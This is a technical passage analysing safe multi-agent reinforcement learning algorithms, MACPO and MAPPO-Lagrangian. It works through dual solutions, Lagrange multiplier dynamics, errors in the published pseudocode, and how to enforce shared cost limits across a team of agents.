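Achiam and colleagues use the same problem for a single agent in CPO. The other agents' updates enter MACPO's version only through $g$, which the agent calculates with $M$. (*SafeDiSTL* describes both surrogates as accounting for earlier updates, but the cost gradient in Gu and colleagues' pseudocode does not.)

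### Solving for two multipliers

The policy may have thousands of parameters, but with one cost the dual problem has only two unknowns. Give the cost constraint a multiplier $\lambda$ and the KL constraint a multiplier $\eta$. (Gu and colleagues write $v$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second.) The Lagrangian is

$$g^\top x - \lambda\,(e + b^\top x) - \eta\,\big(\tfrac12 x^\top H x - \delta\big),$$

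and setting its derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$x = \frac{1}{\eta}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

So $\lambda$ determines how far the step turns away from higher cost, and $\eta$ determines its length. Putting this $x$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the two multipliers, which the agent minimizes:

$$\frac{q - 2r\lambda + s\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \eta\delta - \lambda e, \qquad q = g^\top H^{-1} g,\quad r = g^\top H^{-1} b,\quad s = b^\top H^{-1} b.$$

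If the best step without the cost constraint already respects the limit, then $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = \sqrt{q/(2\delta)}$. Otherwise the solution is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - e^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \eta e}{s}.$$

With several costs, there is no formula this simple, so the agent has to solve a small optimization problem over $\eta$ and one multiplier per cost.

Achiam et al. (CPO) and Gu et al. (MACPO) both print the dual for a KL constraint without the factor of ½. An implementation that uses this dual unchanged takes steps about 29% shorter than the trust region allows. Gu et al. also print the cost limit $c$ where the excess over that limit should be, probably because $c$ stands for the excess in the CPO paper.

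### A worked step

Suppose an agent's policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$. The KL constraint then limits half the squared length of the step to 0.02, so the step can be at most 0.2 long. Suppose also that the reward gradient is $(1, 0)$, the cost gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the cost is 0.06 below its limit.

Without the cost constraint, the best step is $(0.2, 0)$. It would raise cost by $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, twice the available room. For the constrained step, $q = 1$, $r = 0.6$, $s = 1$ and $e = -0.06$, so

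$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.36}{0.04 - 0.0036}} \approx 4.193, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.6 - 0.06 \times 4.193 \approx 0.348,$$

$$x \approx \frac{(1 - 0.348 \times 0.6,\ \ -0.348 \times 0.8)}{4.193} \approx (0.189,\ -0.066).$$

This step raises cost by exactly 0.06 and keeps 94% of the reward gain. The agent lowers its second parameter, which has no effect on reward, because that offsets nearly half of the cost increase from raising the first.

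The same agent would take quite different steps from other starting costs:

| Cost before the step | $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 below the limit | 0 | (0.2, 0) | +0.2 | +0.12 |
| 0.06 below | 0.35 | (0.189, −0.066) | +0.189 | +0.06 |
| 0.1 above | 1.06 | (0.079, −0.184) | +0.079 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 above | no solution | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.12 | −0.2 |

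An agent that is 0.1 over its limit can get back to the limit in one step and still gain some reward. If it is 0.3 over, no step satisfies both the cost limit and the trust region, because the largest predicted reduction in cost within the trust region is $\sqrt{2\delta s} = 0.2$.

MACPO then takes a recovery step, which moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

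$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

In the example this step is $(-0.12, -0.16)$, and it cuts the predicted excess from 0.3 to 0.1. The formula does not include the reward gradient, and the agent gives up 0.12 of reward. The direction follows from the ordinary constrained step, which turns into this one as the excess approaches 0.2 and $\lambda$ grows without bound. If the gradients stay the same, the agent is 0.1 over the limit at the next iteration and can return to an ordinary step.

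### Multipliers without memory

MACPO recomputes both multipliers at every agent's update and then discards them. In the table, $\lambda$ depends only on the current gradients and the current excess, not on how long the agent has been over its limit. The primal-dual rule reacts late because it adds only a little to a stored $\lambda$ at each iteration.

Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on single-agent tasks, using the same kind of trust-region step for both. In one task, a simulated ant earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrow strip. The stored multiplier kept cost roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350. Cost then spiked because the rule could not raise $\lambda$ as fast as the new behavior required. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept cost within the limit on two simpler tasks, but it could reduce reward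 substantially. CPO, which recomputes its multipliers at each update, generally enforced the constraints better without losing reward.

Without a stored multiplier, the update is sensitive to noise. Suppose the agent in the example has 0.06 of room but estimates 0.12 from an unusually lucky batch of episodes. It sets $\lambda$ to zero, takes the unconstrained step and ends up 0.06 over the limit. A stored multiplier with a small step size would change little after one misleading batch.

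### Finding the direction and the step size

The formulas use $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, but $H$ has one row and one column for each parameter. For a network with 10,000 parameters, $H$ would have 100 million entries and take far too long to invert.

The conjugate gradient method avoids this by finding $H^{-1}g$ as the vector $y$ that solves $Hy = g$. It starts at zero and improves $y$ along one direction at a time, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Each round needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which software can calculate by differentiating the KL divergence twice, without storing $H$. An exact answer could take as many rounds as there are parameters, so implementations stop early with an approximate one. An agent with one cost runs the method once for $g$ and once for $b$, then uses the two results to calculate $q$, $r$, $s$ and the direction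 of the step.

The agent then runs a backtracking line search, which checks the proposed step against the surrogates themselves rather than their linear approximations. If the step fails to improve the reward surrogate or violates a constraint, the agent multiplies it by a factor below 1 and tries again, up to a set number of times.

Suppose that in the worked example the true cost surrogate is slightly curved and rises by $b^\top x + \tfrac12 |x|^2$. The constrained step then raises cost by 0.08 instead of 0.06, and the agent rejects it. If the backtracking factor is 0.5, the agent next tries half the step, which raises cost by 0.035, and accepts it. This gives up half of the predicted reward gain, although 79% of the original step would have satisfied the constraint.

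### Algorithm 2 in order

One iteration of Gu and colleagues' pseudocode for MACPO goes as follows:

1. The agents run the current joint policy and store their observations, actions and rewards. (The printed list omits costs, but the cost critics need them.)
2. The algorithm estimates the joint reward advantage $\hat A(s,\mathbf a)$ with the global reward critic. It estimates each agent's cost advantages with that agent's own cost critics.
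3. It draws a random order of agents and sets $M = \hat A$.
4. The first agent estimates $g$ by weighting the gradients of its log-probabilities by $M$. It estimates $b$ by weighting the same gradients by its own cost advantage, and it estimates $H$ from the average KL divergence.
5. The agent solves the dual, finds the direction by conjugate gradient and searches backwards for an acceptable step size. If the approximate problem has no solution, it takes the recovery step.
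6. The algorithm updates $M$ to account for the agent's new policy, and the next agent repeats steps 4 to 6.
7. After the last agent, the critics train on the totals that the batch actually produced. The pseudocode mentions only the reward critic here, though the cost critics need the same update.

The pseudocode tests feasibility after solving the dual and running the line search. The test has to come first, as it does in Achiam and colleagues' version, because the dual has no finite solution when no step is feasible.

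The scale of $b$ may also be wrong. As printed, the gradient estimates sum all the steps of an episode without discounting, whereas the excess $e$ is discounted. With 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this could make $b$ about ten times too large relative to $e$. The same error in $g$ is harmless, because the trust region fixes the length of the step. Overestimating $b$ makes an agent too cautious while it is within the limit, but is dangerous once the agent exceeds it. If $b$ is twice its true size, a step calculated to remove an excess of 0.1 removes only 0.05.

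Achiam and colleagues had this problem too, but with a different cause. On their more complex robots, they had to give distant time steps less weight in the cost advantages than in the reward advantages. Otherwise CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

### What the approximations cost

In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), Zhao, Yang and colleagues argue that MACPO's Taylor approximations and approximate inversion of $H$ introduce errors too large to ignore. They say these errors often make MACPO's updates infeasible, and that the recovery steps that follow sometimes undo progress and waste samples. They propose a simpler method, MAFOCOPS.

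The point about waste seems right, because a recovery step uses the batch only to reduce cost and ignores its information about reward. If the line search fails at every step size, the agent gets nothing from the batch.

But approximation error only partly explains infeasible updates. In the last row of the table above, the cost is exactly linear and the KL divergence exactly quadratic, yet no step is feasible because the agent is too far over its limit for the size of its trust region. This is probably common early in training. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the ant's limit is 0.2 in discounted cost, and a single cost of 1 anywhere in the first 160 steps of an episode exceeds that limit. An untrained team that regularly hits the wall or topples over would need recovery steps even if every gradient were exact.

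A smaller trust-region size $\delta$ makes the approximations more accurate but reduces the excess that one step can remove, which is $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. Gu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0065 on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and to 0.001 on their robot-arm tasks. For the same $H$ and $b$, the smaller value cuts the removable excess by a factor of about 2.5.

Later papers have changed the recovery step. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), which develops a related single-agent method for average costs, adds the reward gradient to the step so that the agent gives up less reward while it reduces cost. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* adapts the step for agents with more than one cost. The formula in CPO and MACPO works only for an agent with one cost, since with two costs the direction that lowers one may raise the other. Its method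 takes a trust-region step on a weighted sum of the cost gradients, though a step that lowers the weighted sum can still increase one of the costs.

Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin against the remaining errors. In most of their experiments, they learned an estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, added it to the cost, and constrained the total. This almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors on the tasks where they tested it. Algorithm 2 has no such margin, so MACPO's target is the limit itself.

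The second-order calculation also adds computation. In a team of six agents with one cost function each, every iteration needs 12 conjugate gradient solves and six line searches. Gu and colleagues give the Hessian as a reason for offering MAPPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't use one.

From the cost curves of five training runs per task, Gu and colleagues conclude that MACPO's hard constraints ensure "absolute stability in decreasing the cost value". They say MAPPO-Lagrangian's five gradient steps per update may be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

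"Absolute" is too strong, because MACPO by design lets cost rise when it is below the limit, as in the first two rows of the table, and an approximate step can overshoot the limit. *SafeDiSTL* cites sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches as reasons why MACPO cannot guarantee that every episode satisfies the constraint. A more defensible claim is that MACPO responds in full to a measured violation at the next update, whereas a stored multiplier may take many iterations to adjust.

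## MAPPO-Lagrangian: a penalty weight for each agent

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces MACPO's constrained step with a penalty. Each agent subtracts a multiple of its cost advantage from its reward advantage and takes ordinary PPO steps on the result. This is much simpler to implement than MACPO, and Gu and colleagues report that it generally earned more reward. But they cannot have run their published pseudocode, Algorithm 3, as written, because its penalty is always zero.

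### One iteration of Algorithm 3

Each iteration starts as in MACPO, with a fresh batch, a random order of agents, and $M$ set to the joint reward advantage. The critics also supply a cost advantage $\hat A_j(s,a^i)$ for each cost $j$ of each agent $i$.

When agent $i$'s turn comes, it sets one multiplier $\lambda_j$ per cost to zero and forms a combined advantage:

$$M^{\lambda}(s,\mathbf a) = M(s,\mathbf a) - \sum_j \lambda_j\, \hat A_j(s,a^i).$$

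The agent then runs several rounds of updates. In each round it takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective, with $M^\lambda$ in place of the reward advantage, and then adjusts its multipliers.

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.78 and that a sample has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 5. The combined advantage is $3 - 0.78 \times 5 = -0.9$, so the sample lowers the action's probability until it reaches 80% of its old value, where the clipped objective becomes flat. Without the penalty, the same sample would raise the probability until it reached 120% of its old value. There is only one clipping range, so a large cost advantage cannot move the policy further than a small one before the sample stops contributing.

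The derivation in the paper's main text penalizes each sample by $\lambda_j(\hat A_j + e_j)$, where $e_j$ is the excess of cost $j$ over its limit. The pseudocode leaves out $e_j$, which is better because the term can do harm when combined with clipping. The excess is the same for every action, so on average it has no effect on an unclipped gradient. But if the excess is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.78, every sample's advantage falls by 7.8, and an action with a combined advantage of 2 is clipped as if it were a bad one.

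After the last round, the agent keeps its new policy and updates $M$ for the next agent, as in MACPO. $M$ contains only reward, and the next agent subtracts a penalty only for its own costs, so its objective does not include the effect of its actions on earlier agents' costs. The reward and cost critics train at the end of the iteration.

### Why it needs no Hessian

In MAPPO-Lagrangian, clipping discourages large policy changes, and the penalty discourages actions that incur cost. Both need only the gradient of an average over samples, so any standard optimizer can be used.

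MAPPO-Lagrangian's advantage over MACPO is that it needs less computation. Gu and colleagues cite the size of the Hessian as a reason for the method, but MACPO never stores that matrix. If conjugate gradient takes ten iterations, a MACPO agent with one cost needs 20 Hessian-vector products at every update. A MAPPO-Lagrangian agent instead makes five passes through the batch and computes ordinary gradients. In the experiments, each batch had 16,000 time steps, which the agents split into 40 minibatches of 400.

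Extra costs are also easier to handle in MAPPO-Lagrangian than in MACPO, where they complicate the dual problem. Each one adds only a critic, a multiplier and a term in the combined advantage.

### Why its safety is soft

Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's soft. Unlike MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian has no line search to check a new policy against the limit, so it keeps whatever policy the gradient steps produce.

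Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.78 and an action has a reward advantage of 0.8 and a cost advantage of 1. The combined advantage is 0.02, so training makes the action slightly more likely, whether the agent's cost is 5 below the limit or 50 above it. A MACPO agent whose cost was 50 above the limit would probably take a recovery step and ignore reward.

The opposite error is also possible, where an agent well under its limit still avoids every action that earns less than 0.78 of reward per unit of cost. Only changing $\lambda$ can correct either error, so the method's safety depends on its rule for adjusting the multiplier.

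### The multiplier step

With one cost, the rule in Algorithm 3 is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \ \lambda + \alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\,e + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t} w_t\,\hat A^C_t\Big]\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate, $e$ is the excess, $B$ is the number of episodes, $w_t$ is PPO's probability ratio and $\hat A^C_t$ is the cost advantage.

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ puts the two terms on the same scale. The excess is a discounted total, whereas a cost advantage belongs to a single step. If a new policy has an average cost advantage of $x$ at every step, its discounted total cost changes by about $x/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100x$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Multiplying the excess by 0.01 therefore turns an excess of 10 into 0.1 per step. If the new policy's average cost advantage is −0.1 per step, the two terms cancel, so the surrogate predicts that the excess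 will disappear and the multiplier does not change.

That look-ahead is useful because the basic primal-dual rule keeps raising the multiplier until the next batch shows whether a policy change has reduced cost.

The printed formula sums the second term over the steps of an episode when it should average them. With 1,000 steps, this makes the look-ahead 1,000 times too strong. An average cost advantage of only −0.0001 per step would cancel an excess of 10. Cost critics are far less accurate than that, so the multiplier would mostly follow the critic's errors. The sum is probably a misprint, since the line above it in the pseudocode divides by the number of steps.

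That line calculates the excess from the cost critic's average prediction over all the steps in the batch, whereas the constraint limits the discounted cost from the start of an episode. Suppose a robot causes no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step until the episode ends at step 1,000. Its discounted cost from the start is about 0.65, but an accurate critic's average prediction is about 50. The multiplier therefore responds strongly to late violations that barely affect the discounted cost in the constraint. This seems preferable for safety, but it means the multiplier enforces a different limit from the one in the theory.

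The cut-off at zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. A negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing cost. Without the cut-off, an agent that stayed below its limit for 100 iterations might also need many iterations of violations before it received any penalty.

### The multiplier that never reaches the actor

In the pseudocode, each agent sets its multipliers to zero and then computes the combined advantage once, before the update loop begins. So $M^\lambda$ equals $M$ throughout the loop, and the actor trains on reward alone. The agent adjusts its multipliers after each gradient step, but nothing uses the new values, and the next training iteration resets them to zero.

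The experiments rule out a literal reading of Algorithm 3, which would make it HAPPO with some unused calculations. Gu and colleagues gave HAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian the same actor learning rate, clipping range and number of PPO epochs, yet HAPPO largely violated the constraints and MAPPO-Lagrangian learned to satisfy them.

The obvious repair is to rebuild the combined advantage in every round. This is not enough with the published settings. Gu and colleagues list a multiplier learning rate of 0.001. With an excess of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a ratio term that averages zero, one multiplier step adds

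$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 0.0001.$$

After five steps from zero, the penalty weight is 0.0005. For an action with a cost advantage of 5, the penalty would then be 0.0025, which is negligible compared with a reward advantage of 3.

A larger excess still produces only a small multiplier. The simulator assigns a cost of at most 1 per time step, so the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and even a robot that incurs a cost at every time step gets a multiplier of no more than 0.005 after five multiplier steps. The agents may instead adjust their multipliers after every minibatch, which would mean 200 multiplier steps per update rather than five. An excess of 10 would then give a multiplier of 0.02, and the largest possible excess would give 0.2.

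The same table of settings lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78. The paper doesn't define it, but the learning rate has its own entry, so 0.78 is most likely the multiplier's starting value. That leaves four ways to read the method. The table shows the multiplier that each would apply to the actor if the excess stayed at 10, the ratio term averaged zero and each update had five steps:

| How the agent stores its multiplier | In the first iteration | In the 100th iteration |
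| --- | --- | --- |
| As printed | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to 0 at each update, penalty rebuilt every round | at most 0.0004 | at most 0.0004 |
| Reset to 0.78 at each update | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Start at 0.78 and keep the value between updates | 0.78 | about 0.83 |

Only the last two put a noticeable penalty on cost, so one of them probably produced the published results. This is an inference from the settings and the cost curves, made without the trainer code. Gu and colleagues have released that code, and it would show which one they used.

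The same arithmetic makes it doubtful that taking more than five gradient steps on each batch, as Gu and colleagues suggest, would fix inexact updates early in training. If the multiplier starts from zero, an excess of 10 would need 7,800 steps to raise it to 0.78, and that many steps on one batch would move the policy far from the data. Raising the multiplier's learning rate to 1 would be more sensible, because five steps would then bring the multiplier to 0.5.

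The published rate suits a multiplier that persists between updates, but resetting the multiplier would be reasonable with a higher rate. The agent would then solve for a new penalty at each update, much as MACPO does, and violations from long ago would not affect it.

### How adaptive is a multiplier of 0.78?

If the multiplier does persist, it can rise much faster than it can fall. If MAPPO-Lagrangian had the same cost limit on the ant as MACPO, 0.2, the cost could exceed the limit by as much as 99.8 but could never be more than 0.2 below it, since costs are not negative. The multiplier could therefore rise about 500 times as fast as it falls.

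A team with zero cost would lower its multiplier by 0.000002 per multiplier step, so going from 0.78 to zero would take 390,000 steps. Even at 200 multiplier steps per iteration, that is 1,950 iterations, or about 31 million simulation time steps.

Once a team has learned to avoid the walls, the method would therefore act like a fixed penalty of at least 0.78 per unit of cost. Constraints were supposed to replace this kind of hand-picked penalty. The value may still be a good one, and if Gu and colleagues tuned it, the tuning would account for some of the method's success.

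Their results offer weak evidence for this. They report that both methods reached zero cost on all their MuJoCo tasks, including the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a cost limit of 5. A multiplier that relaxed properly should let cost rise towards 5 if that earned more reward. But MACPO, which has no stored multiplier, also reached zero, so perhaps the runner had little to gain from getting closer to the obstacles.

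### How a persistent multiplier goes wrong

A faster learning rate makes the multiplier properly adaptive but causes other problems, most of which appear in a small model. Suppose a team has one cost with a limit of 10, and a multiplier of 0.5 would hold that cost steady. In each iteration, the policy update changes the cost by $10 \times (0.5 - \lambda)$. The multiplier then changes by 0.05 times the excess, but cannot fall below zero. The team starts with a cost of 4 and a multiplier of zero.

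| Iteration | Cost | Multiplier afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 15.2 | 0.30 |

The multiplier lags behind the cost. When the cost passes the limit in iteration 2, the multiplier is still below 0.5, so the cost keeps rising. By iteration 5 the cost is falling quickly and the multiplier has reached twice the value needed, so the cost overshoots to 2.9. The multiplier then drops almost to zero and the cycle begins again.

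In this model the oscillation never dies out. The average cost over iterations 2 to 10 is 10.1, so a smoothed cost curve would look almost perfect, even though five of those nine policies exceed the limit.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 worsens the violation. The cost then peaks at about 32 and stays above the limit for 14 iterations in a row. A higher rate shortens the violation but makes the multiplier sensitive to noise. At a rate of 0.5, a batch that overestimates the cost by 4 raises the multiplier by 2, which is four times the value needed.

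A proportional term, the "P" in the PID method, helps a lot here. It adds a penalty for the current excess to the penalty for accumulated excess. If the model's multiplier also includes 0.05 times the current excess, the cost peaks at 15 and stays within 1.3 of the limit from iteration 5 onwards.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the basic rule with a PID rule on eight single-agent tasks and found that neither was consistently better. On a task where a robot travels between goals with a cost limit of 10, the basic rule ended with an average cost of 9.1 and the PID rule with 27.5. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary with a limit of 25, both rules met the limit and the PID rule earned more reward (46.1 against 41.8). The PID runs all used the same gains, so the high cost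 on the first task may partly reflect poor tuning, but needing to tune the gains for each task is also a drawback.

Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Gu and colleagues list a single value of 0.78 for all their robots.

### Optimizers, caps and scaling

Implementation details change how the multiplier behaves. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a library of safe-learning algorithms, describes a persistent multiplier for single agents that starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035. The library updates it once per epoch from the measured episode cost, using Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. The first update therefore raises the multiplier by about 0.035 whether the cost exceeds its limit by 1 or by 25.

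Adam also has momentum, which smooths the updates but adds to the lag. Suppose the cost is 25 above the limit for ten epochs and then drops to 5 below it. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the multiplier keeps rising for another 13 epochs.

The order of the updates also matters. OmniSafe, another library, updates the multiplier from the measured episode cost before it updates the policy. The latest measurement therefore affects the next policy update, and the problem in Algorithm 3 cannot arise.

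Some implementations can also cap the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* page lists an optional upper bound, which is off by default. A cap limits overshoot, but if it is below the value needed to meet the cost limit, the violation continues. In the model above, a cap of 0.4 would let the cost rise by 1 in every iteration. If no policy can meet the cost limit, a multiplier without a cap keeps growing forever.

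A growing multiplier also changes the effective size of the policy's steps. With a multiplier of 10, the cost part of the gradient is ten times as large as with a multiplier of 1, so a learning rate that worked early in training may later be too high. Hoang, Subramanian and colleagues say this dependence between the learning rate and the multiplier is one reason primal-dual methods are hard to use in practice, and they propose adaptive methods to deal with it.

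SafePO handles the problem by dividing the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$, which makes it a weighted average of reward and cost. At $\lambda = 0.78$, the weights are 56% for reward and 44% for cost. At $\lambda = 99$, the weight on reward is 1%, so an agent with a cost limit it cannot meet nearly stops learning its task.

Normalization may matter even more for MAPPO-Lagrangian. PPO implementations often rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Algorithm 3 has no such step, and whether the penalty is applied before or after it makes a big difference. If an implementation rescales reward and cost advantages separately, the real penalty per unit of cost is

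$$\lambda \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the reward advantages}}{\text{standard deviation of the cost advantages}}.$$

Suppose the multiplier is 0.78, the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 5, and the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of cost then has a penalty of 3.9. As the team learns to avoid the walls, costs become rare and the standard deviation of the cost advantages might fall to 0.1, which would raise the penalty to 39 per unit with the same multiplier. Separate rescaling could explain why 0.78 worked for robots with different rewards. It would also mean that anyone who reuses 0.78 with raw advantages is training with a very different penalty.

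There is little direct evidence about how multipliers behave in teams. Gu and colleagues plot costs and rewards but not the multipliers, so it is unclear from their curves whether the early cost fluctuations came from lag, noise or too few gradient steps. Satheesh and Powell (2025) add a cost estimator to a Lagrangian version of multi-agent PPO for controlling traffic signals. A better cost estimate would reduce the noise in the multiplier but would not remove the lag, which occurs in the model above even though every cost is measured exactly.

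## Costs that agents impose on each other or share

MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes each agent only for its own costs, but an agent's actions can also raise its teammates' costs. With one cost per agent, the Lagrangian for the whole team is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^k\big(J^k(\pi)-c^k\big).$$

Changing agent $i$'s parameters $\theta^i$ can change every $J^k$, so its gradient is

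$$\nabla_{\theta^i}\mathcal L = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t)\Big(A-\lambda^i A^i_C-\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda^k A^k_C\Big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ is the reward advantage of the joint action at time $t$, and $A^k_C$ is the advantage of the same joint action for agent $k$'s cost. The last sum covers the effect of agent $i$'s action on the other agents' costs, with each cost weighted by the multiplier of the agent that incurs it.

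The practical objective of Gu and colleagues keeps the first two terms and drops the last. The last term is already missing from MACPO's constrained problem, which MAPPO-Lagrangian adopts.

The omission does little harm on the ant tasks. Every leg has the same torso cost, so the missing terms are multiples of the remaining term. With four agents and a multiplier of 0.78 each, the full penalty would be 3.12 per unit of cost instead of 0.78, and larger multipliers could make up the difference. Good results on the ant tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method works when one agent harms another.

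### What goes wrong at a junction

In the earlier red-light example, agent 2 runs the light with probability $p$. Each time it does, the team earns a reward of 1 and agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 from a jam it cannot avoid. Agent 1's cost limit is 0.5.

With the full gradient, agent 2 gains $1-0.99\lambda^1$ from running the light. This gain turns negative once agent 1's multiplier passes about 1.01, and agent 2 then begins stopping more often. The best safe policy has $p$ at about 0.505, which puts agent 1's cost exactly at its limit.

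Under MAPPO-Lagrangian, agent 2 has no cost of its own, so it always gains 1 from running the light and $p$ climbs to 1. Agent 1's cost settles at 0.99 and its multiplier grows without bound. The growing multiplier only adds noise to agent 1's training, because it magnifies the errors in agent 1's estimated cost advantage. In each sample, that estimate is positive if agent 2 ran the light and negative if it stopped, whatever agent 1 did, so the errors cancel on average.

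If the agent that would be harmed can protect itself, the team may become safe but earn less reward than it could. Suppose a truck and a bicycle reach a junction together. The team earns a reward of 1 if the truck crosses and 4 if the bicycle crosses. If both cross, they collide, and the bicycle incurs a cost of 1 while the truck incurs none. The bicycle's cost limit allows almost no collisions. The best safe arrangement is for the truck to wait, which earns 4. If the bicycle protects itself by waiting instead, the team earns only 1.

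MAPPO-Lagrangian reaches the other outcome, in which only the truck crosses and the team earns 1. The truck always gains 1 by crossing, so it never waits, and the bicycle stops crossing once its multiplier rises past 4. With the full gradient, the truck yields as soon as the multiplier passes 1, because the bicycle is still crossing at that point.

The repair needs no new critics. MAPPO-Lagrangian already estimates every agent's cost advantage from the joint batch, so it could subtract all the weighted cost advantages from the reward advantage once, before the first agent updates:

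$$M^1 = \hat A-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^k\hat A^k_C.$$

The factor $M$ would then carry both rewards and costs to later agents. This would make each agent's training signal noisier, because in a team of ten the signal would include nine teammates' costs, and the agent may have no influence on most of those costs.

### One multiplier for one shared limit

When the whole team has a single cost, the Lagrangian has one multiplier, $\lambda$, and every agent's gradient contains the same combined advantage $A-\lambda A_C$. At the best safe policy, each agent that can trade reward against cost should gain about the same reward, $\lambda$, from its last unit of cost.

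Suppose two agents have multipliers of 0.5 and 2. The first accepts actions that earn as little as 0.5 of reward per unit of cost, while the second rejects actions that earn less than 2. If one unit of allowed cost moves from the first agent to the second, the first loses about 0.5 of reward and the second gains about 2, so the team earns about 1.5 more at the same total cost.

Suppose the first agent earns $2\sqrt{x}$ and the second $8\sqrt{x}$ from using $x$ units of cost, with a shared limit of 8. An equal split gives each agent 4 units, and the team earns 20. The marginal reward is then 0.5 for the first agent and 2 for the second. Moving one unit from the first agent to the second raises the team's total to 21.4. The gain is slightly less than 1.5, the difference between the marginal rewards, because returns diminish. With a single multiplier of about 1.46, the first agent uses 0.47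 units, the second uses 7.53, and the team earns 23.3.

Separate multipliers are correct for per-agent limits, where a higher multiplier means only that meeting that agent's limit gives up more reward. The number of multipliers should therefore match the number of limits. A team can also have both shared and per-agent limits. *SafeDiSTL* uses one multiplier for the shared cost, updates it from the undivided team cost, and allows separate penalty terms for individual constraints.

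Giving each agent its own copy of a shared multiplier is harmless if all copies start at the same value and follow the same updates. If they start at different values, the ordinary primal-dual rule does not close the gap, because it adds the same excess to every copy. Copies that start at 0.5 and 2 stay 1.5 apart unless one reaches zero. The team's cost can then settle exactly on the limit while the team keeps losing reward, which the cost curve does not show.

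Algorithm 3 could produce such a gap by itself if its multipliers persisted between updates. Its look-ahead term uses each agent's own probability ratios, so agents with the same cost measurements would still adjust their multipliers by different amounts.

### How four safe steps add up to a violation

A shared limit also creates a problem for methods that check each agent's update separately. Suppose a team has a cost of 8 and a limit of 10, and each of four agents has a proposed update that would add 2. Each update passes its own check because $8+2=10$, but the predicted cost after all four updates is $8+4\times2=16$, which exceeds the limit.

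MACPO's separate checks allow this. There are three obvious remedies:

| Remedy | Increase by each agent | Predicted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 |
| Split the remaining room equally | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 10 |
| Halve every step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| Carry earlier increases forward | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

Splitting the room under the cost limit among the agents is simple and lets them update in parallel, but it can waste some of that room. If there are 2 units of room, and three agents gain 1 unit of reward per unit of cost while a fourth gains 5, an equal split yields a total reward of 4. Giving all the room to the fourth agent yields 10. Agents that don't need their share also leave it unused.

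Smaller steps reduce the overshoot but don't eliminate it. With steps a quarter as long, the total in this example would reach exactly 10. But if the next iteration started at 9.5, each agent could still add 0.5, bringing the total to 11.5. Quartering the step length also means dividing MACPO's KL threshold by 16, which would slow every agent's learning even when the team is far below the limit. Recovery steps would also be a quarter as long.

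Carrying changes forward uses the room exactly. If agent 1 adds 2, agent 2 starts its check at 10. If agent 2 then finds a better policy that lowers cost by 1, agent 3 may use that unit. With $w^l$ for agent $l$'s probability ratio, agent $m$'s check becomes

$$J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[w^1w^2\cdots w^m\,\hat A_C\big]\ \le\ c,$$

where the average gives later time steps less weight, in line with the discount. This is the factor $M$ applied to cost. The constant that earlier updates add is harmless in the reward objective, but it matters in a cost check, because it is the room that earlier agents have already used.

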